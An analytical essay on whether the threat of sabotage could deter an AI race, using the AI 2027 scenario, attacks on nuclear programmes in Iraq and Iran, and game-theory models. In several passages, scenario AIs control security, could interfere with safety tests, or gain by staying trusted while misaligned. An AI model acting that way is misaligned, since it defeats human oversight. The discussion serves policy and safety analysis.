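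Tabletop exercises offer a partial check on these guesses, because players have to respond to one another. Abecassis saw covert sabotage slow both countries and stop neither in two games, Superintelligence Rising and one based on *AI 2027*. This resembles the slowdown ending but isn't independent support for it, because one game comes from the same scenario, which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote using tabletop exercises. Abecassis himself calls the sample limited. A RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency is more useful for thinking about how a victim might react. RAND ran it four times with different participants, who played senior officials advising the president. It began with a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. A sabotaged AI laboratory might face the same uncertainty, although the target in the exercise was not an AI project. The laboratory might blame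 the wrong rival or mistake its own system's misbehaviour for a foreign attack.

### Protection from missiles and protection from hackers

The Chinese site in the scenario is hard to hack, but it is easy to find and, with 60 per cent of China's AI computing power by August 2027, an obvious target for missiles. Its location at a nuclear plant might protect it somewhat, since an attacker would risk hitting the reactors. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the concentration makes the Chinese more cautious, because one failure could stop everything.

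Nobody in the story builds the site underground, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that would be impractical. They say that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, so a state might try to bury one to protect it. Construction could then take three to five times as long, adding several years, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would also be much harder than cooling the smaller machines that already run there. Insiders and hackers could still damage the site, and rivals could sabotage it during the long construction.

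They add that expanding a finished bunker to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese site grows from the equivalent of 2 million advanced chips to 5 million in about six months, and its power use doubles. At that pace, a bunker designed for one year's chips would be too small soon after it opened.

The argument is weaker if a standoff lasts. Suppose an ordinary data centre takes two years to build and a buried one takes six to ten. A state that expects superintelligence in three years has no reason to start digging, but it would have time to finish if it expected the threat of sabotage to hold everyone back for a decade. If MAIM works, it therefore gives states time to build defences that would undermine it. Hendrycks and colleagues would prevent this with agreements not to fortify, which they compare to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers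 limited their missile defences so that they would remain vulnerable to each other. They worry that even rumours of a fortified project could frighten a rival, which suggests that the agreements would need inspection. The problem is smaller if the standoff is as temporary as they intend.

Hardening a project against hackers is much easier than hardening it against physical attack. After Agent-2 is stolen, OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres. Copying such a large system would then take more than three months, and the change barely slows research. Stopping sabotage takes more than this, because a saboteur doesn't have to move a huge file. Still, a government can probably cut a site off from the internet much sooner than it can bury it.

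Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect frontier projects to improve their security as the stakes rise, with more guards, closer monitoring and large numbers of AI systems that find and fix software flaws. Covert sabotage and cyberattacks might then stop working, leaving a state that wanted to stop its rival with only missiles. That standoff would be dangerously unstable, because there would be no milder warnings left that might make a rival back down. They add that one frightened government finding that its hackers could no longer get in would be enough to create this instability.

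Hendrycks and colleagues unintentionally strengthen this objection. If isolating a data centre is practical but burying it is not, developers will probably protect themselves from hackers and remain exposed to missiles. Hardening would then leave states with only the rungs of the escalation ladder they are least willing to use. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that strikes are probably unnecessary because insiders and hackers would always find a way in. The slowdown ending partly supports them, since attacks through suppliers, staff and power still reach the Chinese site a year later, but those attacks only slow it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that even during wars, states with strong hacking forces have rarely managed severe and precisely targeted cyberattacks. The most likely result of hardening may be that states can still slow a project by hacking but need missiles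 to stop it.

The scenario supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point that defences take resources away from research, since part of China's slowdown comes from its own precautions. But the developer decides which research to cut. DeepCent protects its performance and cuts back on alignment, as any developer afraid of losing the race might. Slowing research through the threat of sabotage reduces misalignment risk only if the lost research would have made the system more capable and not safer.

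AI-run defences are a further danger. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity because Agent-4 is its best hacker and the company fears Chinese spies. Agent-3 reads Agent-4's code and reports anything suspicious, but Agent-4 is much smarter. China also puts its AI in charge of data centre security. In June 2028, when American diplomats warn that this system is probably misaligned, the Chinese run American-designed tests in their own data centres and find nothing wrong. The Americans ask how long the system has been in charge of security there, because it could have interfered with the tests.

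This part of the scenario depends less on exact dates than most of the others. A developer that expects attacks by foreign AI systems will want its best AI to defend it, but that AI is also its newest, which its staff have had the least time to study. The threat of sabotage would lead the developer to give that AI more access and trust, which would make any misalignment more dangerous. The developer could reduce this problem by using older, better understood systems for defence, but they would protect it less well.

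### Outside testers and staff who raise alarms

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the benefit of keeping a misaligned system from escaping may be small. Agent-4 has little reason to leave, since it can gain far more by staying trusted and designing its successor, and an escape might expose its misalignment. They acknowledge that a misaligned system might still try to escape, for example if it couldn't pass its goals on to its successor. An isolated site would then be valuable, but it does nothing to stop a system that chooses to stay.

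People are the main protection against such a system. OpenBrain's secret project includes about 200 of its own staff, of whom around ten work on alignment. The problem reaches the committee because researchers notice the signs and write a memo, which somebody leaks. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people know enough to raise an alarm and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so in public. The chance that at least one speaks is 65 per cent. If clearance requirements exclude half of them, it falls to 41 per cent. If isolation and surveillance also halve each remaining person's chance of speaking, it falls to 23 per cent. In the story, the leak happens even though OpenBrain has already fired safety sympathisers and the government has started wiretapping employees. A project that feared sabotage as well as theft might impose stricter secrecy.

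After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain quickly vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them in, which multiplies its expertise by five and makes groupthink less likely. They question separate copies of Agent-4 that can't communicate, and the copies contradict one another, which persuades the leaders to shut Agent-4 down. This method didn't require an open site, so OpenBrain could have cleared the same people in May, when it was removing its own safety sympathisers, and might then have reached the same conclusion while it still had a lead. METR's examination of Anthropic suggests that a company can let outsiders study its internal work, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily, and a government guarding a project against attack might refuse.

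Safety researchers in a closed project can still get a warning to its leaders, but the leaders can ignore it without anyone outside finding out. In the race ending, Chinese safety researchers convince their leader that misalignment is a real danger, although they work in a more closed system than the Americans do. In the slowdown ending, the same government gives in to wishful thinking. Publicity doesn't guarantee that leaders will act on a warning either. In the race ending, OpenBrain's committee votes to carry on even though the memo has been on the front page of a newspaper.

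## Attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran

Kokotajlo and colleagues had to guess how a government would react if a rival sabotaged its most important project. Governments have attacked each other's nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and Hendrycks and Khoja cite American efforts to stop Iran's by force as a precedent for MAIM. These attacks offer evidence on how long sabotage delays a programme, whether the target then hides or fortifies its work, and whether it tries harder or gives up.

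A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor, or uranium that is about 90 per cent uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Engineers usually raise this share, a process called enrichment, with fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Iraq first sought plutonium and switched to enrichment after Israel bombed its reactor.

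### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq had bought from France and had not yet started up. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) describes earlier covert Israeli attempts to slow the project. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory and damaged two reactor cores meant for Iraq, and they may also have killed three engineers who worked for the programme. Israel in effect climbed an escalation ladder like the one in the MAIM proposal, but Iraq did not back down at any step.

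Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter, a political scientist, thinks it caused no substantial delay. One of his reasons is that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Even the most compact bomb needs about 5 kilograms, and estimates of what Osirak could make in a year varied widely:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
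|---|---|---|
| The CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Iraq would also have had to avoid discovery. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor's pool about 1,200 times. Reiter thinks the technicians or international inspectors would have noticed, and France would have stopped supplying fuel.

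Jeremy Tamsett makes the main argument for the raid. He points out that Iraq had no bomb by the time of the 1991 Gulf War, and argues that losing the reactor had forced it onto the enrichment route, where it met problems it could not solve. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, add that bombing can deter foreign suppliers, as when France refused to help Iraq's programme after the raid. Reiter, answering Tamsett, points out that Iraq still bought centrifuge technology from West Germany. He also thinks other technical problems, such as designing the explosives, would have kept Iraq from having a working bomb by 1991 whichever material it used.

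Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), used newer Iraqi sources and partly agrees with both sides. She finds that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also started a secret weapons programme where none had existed. In her view, the reactor was meant to give Iraqi scientists experience they could use later, if Iraq acquired a more suitable reactor outside international monitoring. Reiter disagrees about Iraq's intentions before the raid, and reports that Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel's attack led Iraq to pursue a bomb when it had only been preparing the option.

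### Iraq's hidden programme

The evidence about what Iraq did next is stronger than the evidence about whether the attack delayed its programme. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, his leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned two years earlier. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq secretly built something else. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their factories.

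By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. Fuhrmann and Kreps explain that American and allied bombing in 1991 had limited success because the attackers did not know which nuclear plants existed or where they were. The secrecy that followed the first attack therefore made the second less effective.

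On 17 August 1981, ten weeks after the raid, the US State Department's intelligence branch concluded that Israel had set Iraq back temporarily but might have strengthened its interest in a bomb. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), which reports that assessment, adds that the Iran–Iraq war, which had begun in 1980, helped to end Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms, so some of the change in Iraq's programme might have happened without the raid. Still, the American inquiry into Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), concluded that the loss of the reactor had "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program".

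According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These widely repeated figures may come only from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist who gave the same numbers in a 2003 television interview. Reiter notes that a weapons inspector who had once written with Hamza came to think he exaggerated. The growth itself is more certain than its size, because Saddam's release of Jafar and the plants that inspectors found after the war also point to a larger effort.

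Iraq's larger effort after the raid did not necessarily bring it closer to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer notes that the programme was grossly inefficient, and it might have taken longer than a quiet programme built around the reactor. But if Jafar's timetable was realistic, Iraq would have had enough material for its first bomb about 13 years after the raid, with much more to follow, and no outsiders would have been in a position to object.

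### Stuxnet at Natanz

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had disrupted enrichment at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) calls it the first network attack known to have caused physical damage across a border. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted responsibility, though most analysts believe they made it together. Stuxnet is probably the closest historical match for the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues place low on their escalation ladder.

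Outside analysts usually estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 of the 9,000 or so centrifuges at Natanz and replaced them within months. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that a worm had caused problems for a "limited number" of machines. The outside estimate is uncertain, because Iran may have removed some centrifuges that were already unreliable. The programme didn't shrink afterwards, and Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by the time it accepted limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement.

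Lindsay argues that Stuxnet suggests hacking gives strong states a little more power over weak ones, because a weapon of this kind is so complicated to build and defence is easier than people generally assume. Many strategists had believed that hacking favoured weak states, since it was cheap and anonymous. If Lindsay is right, a state trailing in AI, which has the most reason to attack under MAIM, may be the least able to do so by hacking. Lindsay wrote before AI systems could find software flaws by themselves. Such systems may have made attacks easier, but the leader in AI would presumably have better ones.

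He also finds that hacking is most attractive when deterrence holds and neither side dares to attack openly. This supports the expectation that America and China would be more likely to hack each other's AI projects than to bomb them. It also suggests that they would use the kind of sabotage that delayed Iran by months.

A single attack may need to be judged together with others. According to a Hertie School event page, Lindsay later came to see Stuxnet as part of a set of discreet campaigns that lasted two decades and included the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists. Nobody can say how much sooner Iran would have reached its present position without these campaigns. But by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and Israel and the United States still had to decide whether to bomb.

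Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme only briefly, but unlike the later bombing, it did not disrupt inspections at Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, visited the plant before and after the worm struck, and outside estimates of the damage rely on their counts of the centrifuges.

### Fordow and the strikes of June 2025

Iran began protecting its nuclear programme long before anyone bombed its enrichment plants. In 2009 it revealed a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that Iran had built its underground sites because the United States and Israel threatened to attack, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports. He had an interest in blaming them,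 and a government might also bury a plant to hide what it is doing, but his explanation fits the history. Iraq bombed Iranian nuclear facilities during the war of the 1980s, and Reiter wrote in 2005 that Iran, like Iraq and North Korea, had learned from Osirak to disperse and conceal its sites.

Inspectors could still enter Fordow and Natanz. IAEA (2024) records that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, visited both sites in November 2024, when they were under regular inspection. Before the strikes, the agency inspected sites in Iran almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Burial protected Fordow from most bombs without shutting out observers. This distinction is useful for AI because people often assume that a hardened project must also be closed.

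On 12 June 2025 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June, and on 22 June the United States struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, dropping its largest conventional bombs on Fordow.

The American government's estimates of the delay varied widely. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the setback at months, and in July the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years. A November 2026 Reuters report, carried by CNA as *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), said the campaign "destroyed or badly damaged" Iran's enrichment plants other than one at Isfahan. Nobody from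 outside has since inspected Fordow to check the damage.

Estimates based on damaged buildings also leave out the uranium Iran had already enriched. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium goes into the early stages, so a country with a stock at 60 per cent has little left to do. By the IAEA's usual measure, Iran's 440.9 kilograms would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. A small plant might be enough for that last step, and on 12 June Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

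### What inspectors lost

The IAEA's access in Iran shrank in stages, according to what the Iranian outlet Tabnak (2026) describes as the text of the agency's November 2026 report. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and by mid-November inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the strikes had missed (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA's board then demanded more information about Iran's uranium, and on 20 November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

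A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The inspections did not go ahead as he expected. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in September, and that the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month for the first time in 20 years.

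The agency currently cannot locate Iran's highly enriched uranium or a further 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material. Grossi reported on 13 November that the agency is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material from peaceful uses. The agency can no longer tell whether Iran is making a bomb, and has not found that it is. Iran has always denied wanting one. Five days later, Grossi said that Iran was now making the inspectors' return depend on a wider political settlement, as Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported.

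Iran blames the attacks for all of this. According to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, its ambassador told the IAEA's board that the agency's loss of knowledge "has a cause". Critics can reply that Iran was withholding information long before June 2025, and that a government with nothing to hide could let inspectors into the ruins. Both points are partly right. Iran had been hiding some things, but it had let inspectors into its main enrichment plants until the strikes interrupted those visits.

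Tehran also treats requests for inspection during the war as an attempt to gather intelligence for further strikes, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026), and twice within 18 months an attack had followed critical findings by the agency. An Iranian deputy foreign minister accused the agency of probably wanting to see the damaged sites to find out how well American weapons had worked. Almost any state under attack would have the same reason to refuse, because an accurate damage report helps anyone deciding whether to bomb again, whatever the inspectors intend. The American government has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

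This makes it less likely that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope. Threats and inspections can exist together. Iran accepted close inspection for years while Israel and the United States were threatening it, and the 2015 agreement added limits on enrichment. But once they carried out the threat, Iran saw the inspectors as part of the attack. Inspections might therefore last if the threat never has to be carried out, but probably not if states must occasionally carry it out to keep it credible.

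Whether Iran is now working harder on a bomb is unknown, since the people who would have noticed are no longer there.

### When states attack, and when they hold back

Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case since 1941 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that most attacks took place during existing wars. As of January 2012, they counted only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007, both against countries that Israel had fought several times. They therefore thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested. They also doubted that it would work, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden some, and had the experts to rebuild.

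Their first judgement held for 13 years. By June 2025 Israel and Iran had exchanged missile strikes, so they had begun to build the history of violence that Fuhrmann and Kreps look for. Their second judgement seems to have held up better, though the full damage is still unknown.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an earlier study by Fuhrmann and Kreps, supports the defenders of MAIM on whether states would be willing to attack. It found no sign that fear of military retaliation or foreign condemnation deters states from attacking a nuclear programme. States attack when they think the other side might use the bomb or behave aggressively, and they will accept serious consequences to prevent that. But the targets have almost always been states without nuclear weapons, so the finding is weak evidence about whether a state would attack the United States or China. Israel is an exception,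 since Iraq fired missiles at its Dimona site in 1991.

The closest precedent for that is from the early 1960s, when American officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites before it could test a weapon. President Kennedy feared that China's form of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had nuclear weapons, and his administration sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the following month. The United States and China had fought in Korea only a decade earlier, so past conflict alone is not enough to produce an attack.

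State Department planners had argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. Supporters of MAIM can fairly object that this reasoning does not carry over to superintelligence. America expected to be able to deter a nuclear-armed China, and did, but nobody could count on deterring a state with superintelligence. Leaders who believed that would have a stronger motive to attack than Kennedy or Johnson had. But China could not yet strike American cities when Johnson's advisers decided against attacking it, and now it can.

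### Attacks on data centres

Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, within weeks of the start of that year's war. Companies and governments across the region rent computing from such sites for ordinary purposes. The strikes resemble most of the attacks that Fuhrmann and Kreps list, because a state already at war hit something valuable to its enemy's side. They are poor evidence that a state at peace would bomb a data centre to stop a training run.

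Power supply is also a weakness. IAEA (2026) describes a drone strike on 17 May that damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the Emirates, which then needed backup diesel generators. An attacker might stop a large data centre in a similar way, and the developer would lose time but keep its chips.

### What carries over to AI

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target country's nuclear programme is. A country with little more than a research reactor may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. An attack may speed up the programme of a country that has mastered the whole process, because it can rebuild faster, has invested more and has powerful people who want to continue. For countries in between, an attack could have either effect. Braut-Hegghammer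 presents this as a plausible hypothesis based on a handful of cases.

On this scale, the American and Chinese AI industries are advanced programmes, with the engineers and experience to start again after an attack. The case for attacking a programme in its early stages would apply only to some third country. China is a little more like Iraq because it depends on imported chips, as Iraq depended on France. A state that waited for an intelligence recursion before attacking would hit its target at the most advanced stage, when, on her hypothesis, an attack is least likely to succeed.

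Iraq hid thousands of workers and a string of factories from visiting inspectors, which shows that a large project can stay secret. A large AI project would probably be harder to hide because of its energy use, whereas early enrichment work can fit into ordinary industrial buildings, as Katzke and Futerman point out. A government would find it easier to hide what its computers were doing than to hide the computers. A rival would then know where the computers were but not whether their use justified an attack, and false alarms are most likely in that situation.

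An attack is less useful against an AI project than against a nuclear programme, because a trained AI system is a file that can be copied. When Israel destroyed the reactor, Iraq lost the only one it had of that size and spent a decade on a different method. A developer whose data centre burns down loses its chips, but a sensible company keeps copies of its systems elsewhere and can carry on wherever it finds enough computing power. Inspectors also could never certify that a government had handed over its last copy of a dangerous system, whereas uranium can be in only one place at a time, even if nobody knows where.

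Hackers who damaged centrifuges at Natanz gained no uranium by doing so, but AI systems can be copied. Hackers who get far enough into an AI company to corrupt a training run may also be able to steal the system, and their government would be tempted to use it. An operation meant to slow a dangerous project could end with two countries running the same system, one of them without the people who had tested it.

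The largest difference from AI is in the harm that secrecy does. A hidden bomb programme is dangerous because of what its government may do with the bomb. Building a bomb in secret may make it more prone to accidents, but it doesn't make the bomb more likely to act on its own, conceal its faults or resist repair. If Israel's raid delayed Iraq by several years, an analyst could weigh that gain against a more determined and better hidden opponent and still reasonably call the raid worthwhile.

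The same reaction in an AI project would also affect the system being built, because engineers who lose their outside testers, as Iraq and Iran lost their inspectors, lose some of their chances to notice that it is misaligned. The French technicians whom Saddam no longer had to deceive had been a safeguard only for other countries, but outside testers of an AI system also protect the country building it.

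## Game models of waiting and hurrying under threat

States have rarely attacked each other's nuclear programmes, and several things changed at once in each case, so the historical record can't show how much an attack by itself makes engineers hurry. Game theorists isolate that effect by assigning a value to each outcome and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. Their models help to show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but they can't predict what a government will do, because the values are themselves assumptions.

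### Why a bigger disaster may not deter

Most people would expect two rivals to grow more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race for AGI they would not. Tan, a finance researcher, imagines two states that could each deploy AGI now or let the other go first. Four quantities matter:

- V is what an aligned AGI is worth to the state that deploys it first.
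- I is what that state spends to build it.
- π is the chance that the AGI is aligned, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- D is what a misaligned AGI would cost each state.

Tan expects the loser of the race to get almost nothing. If its share is zero, the two states can expect:

state that goes first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

state that waits: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because a misaligned system would harm the state that waited as much as the state that built it. It cancels out when a state compares the two, so going first is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ π. With I = 1 and π = 0.9, that threshold is about 1.1, however large D is.

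Suppose the AGI is worth 1.2 and D is 100. A state that deploys first expects to lose 9.92, and a state that waits expects to lose 10. Each state therefore deploys to reduce its expected loss by 0.08, although both would be far better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of values in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's weapons before it can retaliate, V is what a successful strike is worth, I is the cost of launching it, and D is the cost of retaliation. A state that holds its fire loses nothing, because its rival is afraid to shoot first as well. Striking is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π, so the threshold rises with the damage:

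| Cost of disaster (D) | Value needed to strike first in a nuclear standoff | Value needed to go first in the AGI race |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 112.2 | 1.1 |

The AGI threshold differs from the nuclear one only because of what each state expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that if one state waits, the other will deploy an equally risky system. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the two thresholds would be the same.

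Even a little doubt that the rival will go ahead brings the disaster back into the calculation. If r is the chance that the rival goes ahead when the first state waits, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) ÷ π. If D is 1,000 and the rival has a 10 per cent chance of holding back, the threshold rises from 1.1 to 12.2. This extension isn't in Tan's paper, but it suggests that the result depends on the rival being certain to go ahead.

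### Whether sabotage supplies the missing penalty

Tan proposes a penalty that only the first state pays, so that it doesn't cancel out. A developer would have to deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be 2D to make the developer as cautious as the two states would be if they decided together, since each state would suffer D in a catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still raise the threshold. The payment must also be due before the disaster, because there may be nobody left to collect it afterwards.

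A sabotage threat has some of the same features. The damage falls on the state that builds, and it falls before deployment. Tan doesn't consider sabotage, but it is easy to add. Suppose each state has a chance p of disabling the other's project before deployment, and an attack costs the victim L on top of its wasted investment. The disaster still cancels out, and the threshold becomes

(I + pL) ÷ ((1 − p)π)

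If attacks succeed half the time and L equals the investment, the threshold rises from 1.1 to 3.3. At a threshold of 12.2, the AGI's value would cover the expected cost of a disaster of 100. To raise the threshold that far, attacks would have to succeed 91 per cent of the time if they cause no extra loss (L = 0), or 48 per cent of the time if L is ten times the investment.

So sabotage does impose a penalty, but its size depends on how good the attackers are and not on D. The penalty would grow with the danger only if governments attacked more readily when they feared a worse disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect expect this, since the standoff they describe depends on each state's fear for its survival.

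A threat could do more by changing what each state expects of the other. If American leaders think Chinese leaders might be deterred, r falls, and waiting becomes safer for the United States too. Even a fairly weak threat could therefore have a large effect, as the example with a 10 per cent chance shows. But each side must believe that the other is deterred, and a state that sees its rival move its project into a bunker will probably conclude the opposite.

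Tan's model also contains a strong incentive to hurry, which a sabotage threat could strengthen. A state that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's will think that going first reduces the risk for everyone. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". With I = 1 and D = 100, a state that puts its own chance of alignment at 90 per cent and its rival's at 89 per cent would go first even if the AGI were worth nothing. If sabotage drives the rival's project into secrecy and haste, the rival's chance of alignment falls and the premium grows. For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited AI accident, which many people hope would serve as a warning, might speed up the race by making each state more afraid of the other's AI.

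The example is only illustrative, since a difference of one percentage point is far too small to measure. But it suggests that leaders who sincerely worry about misalignment may not be the ones who slow down.

### What waiting achieves

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In this RAND model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downside of hurrying, both tend to accelerate. If the downside is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan replies that this model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas the suicide region concerns countries already in one.

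In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to pause or to race. They treat pausing as perfectly safe and, based on surveys of AI researchers, assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence, but more slowly. In their main case, when two states are equally capable, racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

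The most important variable is the cost of losing control relative to the value of winning safely. This cost doesn't cancel out here, because a state that pauses makes a disaster less likely. If it still wins, it wins safely, and if its rival has also paused, neither poses a danger. By contrast, waiting doesn't reduce the danger in Tan's model, so the cost cancels out there.

For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

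| Assumptions | Both race if the cost of lost control is below | Both pause, whatever the other does, if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. Uncertainty helps because it makes a sprint less sure to bring victory.

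The two states can make different choices when one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and that losing control would be twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races, because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

Sabotage could help here if the leader threatened the laggard, whereas most writers on MAIM discuss the laggard threatening the leader. If the leader paused and could disable a racing laggard's project about 43 per cent of the time, the laggard would do better to pause too. This figure adds sabotage to their model and assumes that an attack costs the laggard only its chance of winning. The threat works only if the leader spares a laggard that pauses. If the leader attacked in either case, the laggard's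 chances of winning by racing and by pausing would fall by the same proportion, and racing would still be the better choice.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states may be approaching the conditions for a pause, because fear of losing control has grown since 2023. They mostly cite open letters, opinion polls, summits and the founding of AI safety institutes. These show that concern has spread, but they are much weaker evidence of how American or Chinese leaders would weigh that concern against losing a race. The paper is a preprint, and two of its contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that their game is played only once and ends when somebody builds superintelligence. In reality, the loser might keep developing its own system, which might be the one that goes wrong.

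### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

Sabotage threats require states to watch each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information can make everyone less safe, although supporters of MAIM usually assume the opposite.

In their model, each team has a level of capability, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that it avoids disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

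| What the teams know | Bitter rivals, capability counts heavily | Milder rivals, cutting corners counts heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

(The left column uses an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. The right column uses 0.5 for both the enmity and the highest capability.)

Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are the safest because they can't tell whether cutting corners would decide who wins. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. This happens more often among bitter rivals, so full knowledge is the most dangerous case for them.

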